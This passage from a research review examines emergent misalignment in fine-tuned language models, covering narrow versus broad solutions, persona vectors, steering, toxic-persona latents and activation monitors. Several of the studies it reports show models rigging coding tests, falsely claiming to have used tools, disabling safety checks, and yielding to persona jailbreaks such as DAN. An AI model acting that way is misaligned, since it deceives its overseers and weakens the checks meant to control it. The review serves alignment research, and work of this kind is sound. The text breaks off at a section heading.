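where $B_1$ is the strength of the outer layers, and $S$ and $D$ describe the data. With ten kinds of input and ten of output, the hidden layer of a fully shared pathway starts growing 100 times as fast as that of a separate pathway with equal weights. When a network contains both types, the shared pathway reduces the error first, and the separate ones have little left to learn. The winner can also handle routes that never appeared in training, which is the counterpart of a behaviour spreading to new topics.

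The shared pathway wins reliably only once each kind of input appears with about 40% of the kinds of output, which limits what this can explain. The same threshold held for real images, with rotated inputs and permuted labels, in networks with up to 10,000 routes. Fine-tuning on one topic trains only a tiny fraction of the routes through a language model, so it gives the shared pathway hardly any advantage. It is much more plausible that the shared pathway wins during pretraining, which covers a vast number of topics and styles. Pretraining could produce shared machinery for tone or intent that fine-tuning then uses.

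The initial weights also have to be small. Networks with large initial weights learned every trained route but did not generalize to the untrained ones, because they kept their initial features and behaved like the fixed-kernel models that Malladi and colleagues used to describe fine-tuning. The two theories are compatible if the race happens in pretraining and fine-tuning then stays close to the kernel regime. This is reasonable, but these experiments don't test it on a language model.

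### A narrowly misaligned model

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared narrow and broad solutions directly. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but also misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

The first attempt to keep the change narrow mixed in good advice on other subjects. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became broadly misaligned. The general misalignment disappeared completely only when the bad advice was cut to a twelfth of the data, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

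A penalty on changes in other domains worked better. GPT-4o wrote parallel examples on subjects such as finance, with good and bad answers. On these examples, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the original chat model and the model in training, a quantity that is zero when the two make identical predictions and grows as they move apart. They then trained on

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{other domains}}.$$

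The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore represent the narrow solution.

The penalty had to be strong. At lower values of $\lambda$, some models looked narrow, but scaling up their fine-tuned weights brought out general misalignment. They had learned the broad change, but too weakly for it to show. With a high enough $\lambda$, scaling no longer had this effect, and the team used only these models in its comparisons.

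The researchers compared three pairs of narrow and broad solutions, all of which altered layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One pair used a trained steering vector, another a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and the third a rank-32 LoRA adapter. To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the bad medical advice at each norm. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their best loss, and even that loss was higher than the broad solution's.

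To measure stability, they disturbed the weights $x$ of each solution with noise $y$ at right angles to them,

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y,$$

and recorded how quickly the loss rose. It rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level in all three set-ups.

This is weaker as separate evidence than it looks, because in the three-weight model, at least, efficiency and stability come from the same geometry. When we add noise to the model's two solutions, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $y$ equal in length to each solution's weights, the broad solution's output on behaviour 1 falls by 0.5%, while the narrow solution's is typically off by about 15%. The broad weights lie exactly along the features of behaviour 1, so noise at right angles to them doesn't affect that output. The narrow weights are longer, so they receive more noise.

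When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions became broad again, both with the steering vector and with adapters. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) cite this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* as a reason to regard the penalty as a fragile defence, because a little unpenalised training is enough to undo it.

By one measure, though, the broad solution is the bigger change. It moved the model's predictions about twice as far from the original chat model's as the narrow solution did, on both medical and general questions. Soligo and colleagues suggest that the broad direction may be unusually effective at changing what happens in later layers. Consistent with this, they found that it also affects the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow direction does. A small change to the weights can have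 a large effect if the rest of the network already responds strongly to what it alters.

### Why would the broad solution fit better?

Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution fits the medical data better than the narrow one, whereas the simplicity argument usually assumes that both fit equally well and that training picks the simpler one. The finding is odd because a narrow solution could in principle behave identically to the broad one on every medical question.

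Some of this gap is expected, because the narrow models had to keep the penalty low as well as fit the medical data. The return to the broad solution is harder to explain this way, because it happened after the penalty was removed, when training was free to move to a better narrow solution.

Another possible explanation is that the narrow model relies on an imperfect condition, such as "if the question is medical". Training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the broad model gives every bad reply a probability of 0.8, for a loss of $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$. The narrow model gives 0.9 on 95% of the questions, but on the other 5% its condition fails and it gives only 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at 0.86, but so is its loss, at 0.33. The weakness of this explanation is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A model could also avoid the penalty by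 treating every doubtful case as medical, and this wouldn't require a change in its answers on unrelated subjects, such as dictators.

The set-ups may make it hard to learn a condition such as "only in medical contexts". A steering vector is the same for every prompt, so it can't contain a condition, and any narrowness has to come from later layers responding to it differently in a medical context. A rank-1 adapter can respond more to some prompts than to others, but it can only push in one direction. The rank-32 adapter has much more freedom, and training still settled on the broad solution, which is the best evidence that the result isn't only a matter of capacity. But that adapter altered only one layer, so a comparison with adapters on every layer, or with all the weights trained, would better test how ordinary fine-tuning behaves.

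### Other ways to reach or miss the narrow solution

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training, and their results show that the effect depends heavily on which examples are used to constrain the model. Their KL penalty uses the harmful training examples instead of examples from other domains. It blocked both the broad change and the narrow one, because it penalises the model for learning the behaviour in those examples.

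They also mixed ordinary, harmless examples into the training data. Randomly chosen examples reduced broad misalignment only partly and made the answers less coherent. They then chose examples that misaligned models predict much less well than the aligned model does, leaving out refusals. This prevented the broad change while still letting the model learn the narrow one, without a penalty term in the loss.

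Training on a suitable mixture can therefore reach a narrow solution. The simpler mixture used by Soligo and colleagues may have failed because of the choice of examples. If a misaligned model would predict most of the good answers nearly as well as an aligned one, those answers add little to the loss of the broad solution. In the terms of Marty and colleagues, the condition is worthwhile only when the data contains cases where ignoring it substantially increases the loss.

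Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same risky financial advice with several learning schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. They hoped this might lead training to a different solution with equally low loss but better behaviour elsewhere. To detect such a solution, they looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest gap in alignment score.

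The largest gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions. It shrank to about 4 points on 200 general user questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harm, so most of the original gap was probably noise. Training loss largely determined the outcome across the runs. Its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84 on the 320 questions, so the runs that had learned the financial advice best tended to be the most misaligned.

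This shows that the broad solution isn't an accident of one learning schedule. Narrow solutions could still be common, because the search covered only one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended up in the same minimum. The penalty and the selected examples change the loss itself, which is probably a far more effective way to find a different solution.

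### How broad the broad solution is

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models behaved badly to different degrees on different questions, whereas a model that had learned to "behave badly everywhere" should do so about equally on any question that allows it. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average activation for the harmful training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers.

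After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further from the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures overstate the relation for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. In three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which could explain some of the pattern. The relation also held for insecure code, where the nearer prompts were not more open-ended.

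The format of the data also mattered. With the same content, training data written as coding tasks produced on average about half as much misalignment as data written as requests for advice. An explanation based on short descriptions doesn't easily account for this, since "give bad advice" is an equally short rule in both formats. The result fits much better with the formula for the pine, in which a new property spreads to other items in proportion to how similarly the network already represents them.

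This agrees with the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that activations before fine-tuning partly predict alignment scores after it. The predictions explained 27–48% of the variation between questions, and worked about as well with activations from the base model. Whatever makes some questions more susceptible than others seems to be largely in place by the end of pretraining. The two studies use different measures, and neither explains all of the variation, but both are evidence against treating narrow and general as the only two options.

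### Simple relative to what?

In the three-weight model, the broad solution needed a smaller weight change than the narrow one because of the features we gave the model. If the private feature of behaviour 1 has a strength of 10 instead of 1, the same training on behaviour 1 changes behaviour 2 by only 8% as much as behaviour 1, and keeping behaviour 2 at zero increases the squared size of the weight change by only 8%. The features therefore determine which solution is simple, and in a language model they come from pretraining.

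The base model that answered every question with code is another example. It had never learned to be an assistant, so answering everything with code was apparently the easier generalization.

Simplicity, then, may add nothing to the persona account. If we call the villainous solution simple because the model already has a direction for villains, we are only repeating that the direction exists. It would also be circular to call a solution simple because training produced it.

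Soligo and colleagues avoid this circularity because they define efficiency and stability without reference to how broadly a model misbehaves. Their finding that the broad change is more efficient also adds to the persona account, since a narrow change could have been more efficient even in a model that has a direction for villains. But they measured both solutions only after training had produced them. A stronger test would estimate the efficiency of each solution in advance for untried datasets and predict which datasets will lead to broad generalization. The distances of Li and colleagues are a step toward such a test, although they measure similarity between prompts and not the efficiency of a solution.

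The comparison of norms and stability described here used only medical advice and changes to a single layer, so it can't establish that training generally favors broad changes. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, so ordinary training often doesn't reach a strongly misaligned solution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the reason for the broad generalization is still contested and that the competing explanations cannot yet be tested against one another.

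## How are persona directions found, and what happens when they are strengthened or removed?

The persona account requires a model to have already learned directions for whole characters, because what is simple for a model depends on the features it has learned. Some researchers look for these directions by starting from a trait they can describe. Others compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, then interpret the largest changes. Both groups usually test a direction by steering with it.

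### From a description to a vector

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the persona-vector method. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps and applies it to traits including evil, sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making things up).

The trait needs a description precise enough for a second language model to act as judge. For evil, the judge's instructions ask whether a reply actively seeks to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. The researchers then give a model contrasting system prompts, which are instructions that come before the user's first message. Some tell it to show the trait and others tell it to do the opposite. The model answers questions that invite the trait, and the judge removes replies that don't fit their instructions. Finally, the model that the researchers want to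 steer reads both sets of replies. They average its activations over all the reply tokens in each set and subtract one average from the other at every layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell=\bar h_\ell^{\,\text{trait}}-\bar h_\ell^{\,\text{opposite}}.$$

If the average activations were $(5,4)$ for evil replies and $(5,1)$ for their opposites, subtracting them would give the vector $(0,3)$. The first component, which might encode a topic shared by both sets, cancels out. But any consistent difference between the sets remains, even if it isn't part of the trait. If the evil replies are also more theatrical, the vector will contain some theatricality.

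To choose a layer, the researchers steer with each layer's vector and pick the one with the strongest effect on the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which averages the vectors from five pairs of prompts, reports that this method selects layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model. Because the layer is chosen for its steering effect, it is not very surprising that the resulting vector steers well.

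The method fails if the model won't act out the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refuses to produce evil replies when the system prompt contains the word "evil". The researchers took the vector from a fine-tuned version that was more likely to produce such replies and added it to the original model. The mean evil score peaked at 62 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 44, so most replies must have scored near 0 or near 100. Steering therefore made the original model produce evil replies, which it had refused to do when prompted.

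### Side effects of steering

Steering along a direction $v$ replaces an activation $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, and the result depends heavily on the strength $\alpha$. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), traits became more pronounced up to low or moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence declined throughout. Researchers therefore try many strengths and often report the best one that keeps answers coherent.

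Trait directions can overlap. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but steering with the nervous vector alone changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. The spillover in behaviour was therefore much smaller than the overlap might suggest. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that removing the overlap, by forcing all the trait directions to be at right angles to each other, made steering substantially less effective. This suggests that the shared part of each vector contributes to its steering effect.

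### Predicting behaviour from activations

If fine-tuning changes a model's character by moving its activations along persona directions, the distance moved should predict the change in behaviour. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, using four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. Their variant of the method reads the activation at the last prompt token, before the reply begins. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction.

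For each model, the researchers fitted a statistical predictor based on seven directions to runs on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The predictor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A predictor based on an evil vector alone missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64, so a model can move along that vector without becoming noticeably misaligned. The comparison favors the seven directions because their predictor used a more flexible statistical method. With the linear method used for the evil vector, the seven-direction predictor missed 36 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 53 safe ones.

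A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how fine-tuning runs moved the activations. Harmlessness and helpfulness fell along this axis, while power-seeking rose. This does not establish that misalignment has one shared cause, because in two of the four models, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems moved the activations in almost the same direction, though less far. Two Llama runs also moved about equally far along the axis, but 4% of one run's answers were misaligned, compared with 29% of the other's.

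Predicting misalignment from the training data alone is harder. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses 20 datasets of false claims, with five degrees of wrongness in each of four subject areas, and measures where they fall along persona directions in Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning. Within a subject area, the more wrong the data was, the further it lay along the dishonesty direction (median rank correlation 0.80). But across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty reading had almost no correlation with the misalignment that followed (0.05), because the subject areas start from different baselines. Readings for overconfidence and machiavellianism correlated more strongly with misalignment, at 0.55 and 0.78.

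Some traits also spread much less than others. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning open models on sycophantic replies raised their misalignment by less than 5 percentage points. Hallucination may have wider effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on either sycophantic or hallucinated replies, then tested them on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The models complied with 61–91% of the requests after hallucination training and 8–48% after sycophancy training. Without HarmBench results for the original models, we can't tell how much either dataset changed them.

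### Adding evil during training to prevent it

We can reduce a trait by subtracting its vector whenever the model is in use. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose fine-tuning would normally shift the model's activations 5 units along the evil direction. If we add those 5 units ourselves, the weights don't have to change to produce the shift, so the model is only as evil as it was before fine-tuning once we remove the vector. If we add 8 units, training shifts the activations back by 3, and the model ends up less evil than before.

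Grant and colleagues found the second pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. After ordinary fine-tuning on evil replies, the model's activations lay 5.7 units further along the evil vector than the original model's. After preventative steering, they lay 7.0 units less far. The change in the loss $L$ as the steering strength $\varepsilon$ increases explains the reversal:

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}=\sum_t \nabla_{h_t}L\cdot v.$$

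The sum runs over all tokens. While it is negative, adding more of the vector lowers the loss, and training pushes the activations further along $v$. The sum is zero where the loss is lowest, and beyond that point training pushes the activations back. The loss on evil replies was lowest at a strength of 0.75, well below the strength of 2 that Grant and colleagues used for their main tests.

The table gives trait scores out of 100 after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B.

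| Trait in the training data | Vector added during training | Strength | Score without steering | Score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, moderate | Evil | 2 | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Evil, intense | Evil | 2 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| Evil, intense | Sycophancy | 5 | 91.7 | 81.4 |
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | 1.5 | 94.1 | 56.2 |
| Sycophancy | Evil | 5 | 94.1 | 59.2 |

Adding the evil vector gave considerable protection against sycophancy, but adding the sycophancy vector gave little protection against evil. The gradients before fine-tuning predicted this difference. With the evil vector added, training would push both traits down, but with the sycophancy vector added, it would push sycophancy down and still push evil up. Overlap between the two vectors can't explain the difference by itself, because overlap is the same in both directions and the vectors had similar lengths. So the link between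 two traits can be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

Hallucination was harder to prevent. On the same model, steering lowered its score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Tang and Murillo's group also found that hallucination scores stayed high, between 70 and 95 in their three models, at the highest strength they tried.

To test whether preventative steering blocks only the unwanted trait, Grant and colleagues put every evil reply in the training data into capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn if the steering is selective. Without steering, the model wrote 99% of its text in capitals. At a steering strength of 2, this fell to 51%. Higher strengths blocked the evil trait almost completely but also blocked the capitals. Preventative steering therefore also interferes with learning other things from the same replies.

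Standard capability tests can miss such effects. In Tang and Murillo's experiments, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, never varied by more than 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed. But in the larger Qwen model, steering against hallucination cut compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench from 91% to 6%. The vector labeled "hallucination" affected refusal far more than it affected hallucination. Steering against sycophancy slightly improved safety on some benchmarks and slightly reduced it on others. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

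### Searching two million latents

A persona vector can only represent a trait that someone thought to look for. In their study of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues instead let the change in the model's activations suggest the candidates. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it read pretraining text. The autoencoder has 2.1 million latents, of which only 64 are active on any one token. The researchers then narrowed these down in four steps:

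1. They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it, eight fine-tuned on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code, and measured how much each latent's average activation had changed.
2. They ranked the latents by the average increase and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
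4. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths, chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the 10 latents with the strongest effect.

Subtracting these 10 latents from the misaligned models could also reduce misalignment. The toxic persona latent ranked tenth by increase, but it steered GPT-4o towards misalignment more strongly than any other.

Wang and colleagues call it a persona latent because it seems to represent a kind of speaker. Steering with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. It also activates strongly on persona jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign a model an unscrupulous character to get around its safety training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its peak activation scored 0.96 at distinguishing these prompts from ordinary ones and 0.93 at distinguishing them from other kinds of jailbreak. Its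 weaker activation on other jailbreaks is good evidence that it represents more than harmful content.

Among models fine-tuned on synthetic advice and code, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The selection method partly explains this result, because the search began with latents whose activation had risen in nine of the misaligned models. Some versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written text also became slightly incoherent and gave misaligned answers, but the latent was not very active in them.

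### When the latent rises

The researchers next mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. With only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona latent was substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent might therefore serve as an early warning. A model can also move some distance towards the toxic persona before its answers change, much as some of Soligo and colleagues' models looked narrow until the team scaled up their fine-tuned weights.

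The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built for smaller models gave little early warning. It flagged the danger at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16 of 24 runs, earlier in four and later in four.

Wang and colleagues also found some evidence about why training raises the latent's activation. They added its direction to the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good ones. The persona therefore helps to fit the bad data from the start, and testing the simplicity argument requires this kind of measurement before training. A fuller test would also measure how well a narrow change of the same size fits the data.

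### Models without safety training, and training by reward

Wang and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment was a side effect of safety training, which could happen if fine-tuning on bad advice simply undid that training. They fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. It became about as misaligned as the fine-tuned standard version. The helpful-only model already had a misalignment score of 7% before fine-tuning, but its misaligned answers were confined to a few areas, such as recommending suicide to people with ordinary problems.

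The model may also have picked up malice from the training replies. GPT-4o had written these after being told to be wrong, and their wording might have conveyed malice as well as errors. Reinforcement learning removes this source, because the model has no example replies to imitate and receives only a score for each reply it writes. The researchers used it to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that gave higher scores to incorrect answers. The model became misaligned in many of the subject areas, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training.

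o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy persona", or the names of well-known jailbreak characters such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"). This fits the persona account, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers. The search for latents used GPT-4o, so the evidence for a persona direction is much stronger for GPT-4o than for o3-mini.

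### Different latents, different misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues also tested these models on a wider set of prompts, sorted by type of misbehaviour, and found differences between latents and between training datasets that a single misalignment score can hide. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent led it to recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate about facts, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did. At least six of the ten latents had some connection with sarcasm or understatement, including one for descriptions of "what not to do".

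The models fine-tuned on insecure code talked more about control or violating people's privacy, while those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models fine-tuned on obviously bad advice activated a latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Those fine-tuned on subtly bad advice activated a latent for understatement and were less likely to recommend anything illegal. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single latent.

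The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding replies that rigged the tests instead of solving the problem. The model scored zero for misalignment on the main prompts, but it claimed to have used tools it didn't have and was more likely to disable safety checks. Activation of the toxic persona latent rose, though less than in the broadly misaligned models. When the researchers repeated the search on these behaviours, they found a latent for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model more likely to disable safety checks but not to make false claims about tools.

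These results suggest that the model has a group of related characters and tones, which different datasets activate in different proportions, rather than a single villainous persona that bad data brings out. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten latents were much more similar to each other than those of random latents, but far from identical. Some of the variety may come from the method, since a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents could split one broad character into several narrower ones. But that wouldn't explain why the fine-tuned models misbehave in different ways.

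### Re-alignment

A small amount of further training can reverse this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure code examples and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

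However, the model trained on health advice was more likely than the other to keep writing insecure code, and its toxic persona latent fell but did not return to its original level. On the wider set of prompts, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully disappeared after 180 steps. Training on good advice from another subject seems to have suppressed the general character more than the habit of writing insecure code. If so, later training can change one more than the other, even though the model acquired them together.

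### What falls when the toxic persona rises

A search for latents that become more active during training will miss those that become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) uses the same autoencoder to examine the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most during training on bad advice. Many of the strongest relate to giving advice, explaining things or answering questions, as a chat assistant normally does.

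The latent whose activation fell most is the most active of all latents on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. It is also active on text that reads like ChatGPT's usual clear and neutral explanations. Adding it back reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model. Other latents could also reduce misalignment, but they made the answers less coherent.

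Subtracting the assistant latents from the original GPT-4o often did little to misalign it, whereas adding a toxic or sarcastic persona latent did misalign it. OpenAI therefore describes the persona latents as causing misalignment and the assistant latents as protecting against it. On this reading, training on bad advice both weakens the model's usual character and strengthens a worse one, and weakening the usual character is seldom enough to misalign the model.

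Restoring the assistant latent doesn't prove that its loss caused the misalignment, because a strong enough signal to behave like an assistant might override almost any other character, however the model came to adopt it.

### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found similar results without fine-tuning on bad data. They asked three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, discarded the replies in which the model didn't take on the role, and averaged the activations over the rest. Just 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles.

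In all three models, the dimension with the most variation ran from roles like reviewer and consultant to roles like bard and ghost, and the model's default character was close to one end. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all the roles. This axis points in a similar direction to the dimension with the most variation.

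Steering towards the assistant end of the axis made persona jailbreaks much less effective. In most cases, the model gave a harmless answer to the question instead of refusing. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. Qwen, when playing an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in this direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, so the end of the axis opposite the assistant isn't specifically evil.

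Adding the axis to base models also produced more descriptions of helpful human roles, such as therapists and consultants. The assistant therefore appears to draw on characters the models learned before chat training.

Ordinary conversations can also move a model along the axis. In simulated conversations about code or writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. They drifted away from it when users described emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. To test whether distance from the assistant end matters, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. First replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from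 the assistant end, but the demon complied more often. Leaving the assistant character therefore makes harm more likely, to a degree that depends on which character replaces it.

To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for how far its activations extend along the axis. With $v$ as a vector of length 1 along the axis, they replace each activation with

$$h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0).$$

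If $\tau=2$ and an activation's value along the axis is $-1$, the method adds 3 units; if the value is 5, it adds nothing. Unlike ordinary steering, it therefore changes activations only when the model drifts out of character, as measured by a value below $\tau$. Applying the method to several neighbouring layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

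### What steering can prove

If steering a model with a direction produces misaligned answers, this shows that the direction can cause such answers, but not that fine-tuning caused them in the same way. Subtracting the direction from a misaligned model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the subtraction could reduce misalignment even if something else caused it.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a way to connect evidence about steering with evidence about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant vector $b$ to a model's activations. If $b=\alpha v$, where $v$ is a persona vector, then fine-tuning is equivalent to steering, and evidence about one is evidence about the other. This reasoning is correct, but we still need to know whether real fine-tuning meets the condition.

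Grant and colleagues tested the role of the evil vector during training by altering the gradients. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for one pass through the data, changing only the part of the gradient that lies along the vector at every layer and token. When they trained on evil replies without altering the gradients, the evil score reached 90.0. When they forced that part of the gradient to push activations away from evil, the score was 0.5. When they forced it to push towards evil while training on harmless replies, the score reached 97.7. Doing the same along a random direction made no difference. The push towards evil that produced the 97.7 also severely damaged the model's coherence.

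These results show that pushing along the vector during training can create or prevent the trait. But when the researchers removed the gradient's component along the evil vector, so that training no longer pushed directly either way along it, the model still became just as evil, with a score of 89.6.

One explanation is that the vector is an imperfect estimate and nearby directions carry the same trait. Another is that the remaining gradient still moves activations along the vector, because training changes weights and the same weights affect many directions. A stricter test is to remove the direction from the activations themselves throughout fine-tuning and check whether the broad change still appears.

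## Do the shared directions exist before fine-tuning, and does broad change depend on them?

A direction found by comparing a misaligned model with the original could be a product of fine-tuning. Training might change the model's behaviour in many scattered ways, and the direction would then only summarise those changes. The persona account requires that the direction exist before fine-tuning and that the broad change disappear when training can't use the direction.

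The evidence so far leaves both questions open. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a base model, but they chose their latents by looking at models that were already misaligned. Grant and colleagues took their evil vector from an unmodified model, but removing the gradient's component along that vector did not stop the model from becoming evil.

### A persona subspace in an untouched model

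Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, before fine-tuning it. The model writes one answer to a question under a neutral system prompt, then reads that answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the writer as reckless and harmful, and once after a prompt that describes the writer as cautious and helpful. Subtracting the average activations over the answer in one reading from those in the other gives a difference vector. Because the answer's words are identical in both readings, the vector reflects the prompts' descriptions of the writer, and theatrical wording can't contaminate it as it can an ordinary persona vector.

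Nadaf did this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) at 24 layers, which gives 288 vectors per domain. A singular value decomposition then picked out the four directions that best account for them. Each domain therefore has a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The overlap between two such subspaces is

$$\frac{1}{4}\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2,$$

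where the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are the directions for each domain, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to one another. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Random subspaces would average $4/5120$, or about 0.0008. The four domains averaged 0.513, and no pair fell below 0.479.

That is more than 600 times the chance value, but chance is very easy to exceed. The average overlap was 0.801 when the system prompts varied the writing style instead of the writer's character, and 0.455 when they varied the topic. Almost any consistent instruction seems to leave a similar trace in every domain.

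The persona directions are mostly distinct from the style directions, though they overlap somewhat. Nadaf merged the four domains into one eight-dimensional core for each kind of prompt, and the persona core had an overlap of 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core. The persona core also lies fairly close to the direction for the model's default assistant character, with a mean cosine of 0.565.

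### What the first gradient step shows

If harmful training data is already connected to broad misbehaviour in the original weights, the first gradient step should reveal it. To test this, Nadaf used 75 prompts unrelated to the training data, with misaligned and aligned answers of similar length. The margin $M$ is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. With Adam, the first step on a dataset with loss $L$ changes the margin at the rate

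$$R_1=-\nabla M\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L).$$

This is the spillover formula for Adam, with the margin as the other behaviour.

A training step on insecure code raised the margin more than a step on the same code with an educational request on 69% of the prompts. The difference was statistically clear but small, about 7% of the rise common to both. A step on harmless chat raised the margin more than insecure code did (a cosine of 0.024 compared with 0.019), and insecure code with its answers shuffled among the requests raised it most (0.032). A random direction had practically no effect. Training on almost any text therefore seems to favour the misaligned answers at first, for reasons Nadaf could not identify, and harmful intent adds only a little.

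Fine-tuning on each dataset then showed that the first step predicts how far each prompt's margin will move, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The correlations were as strong after 20 steps as after 375, which supports the linear approximation. But the first step on one dataset predicted movement under the other nearly as well, so it mostly identifies prompts whose answers are easy to shift.

The judged answers didn't reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and the educational models 4.5–8.0%. The original model gave none in 400 attempts. A small difference in gradients is weak evidence about intent if the models' behaviour doesn't match it. The gradient calculation also uses all the trained weights without isolating the persona subspace, so even a large difference would not have shown that the connection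 depends on that subspace.

### Training without the subspace

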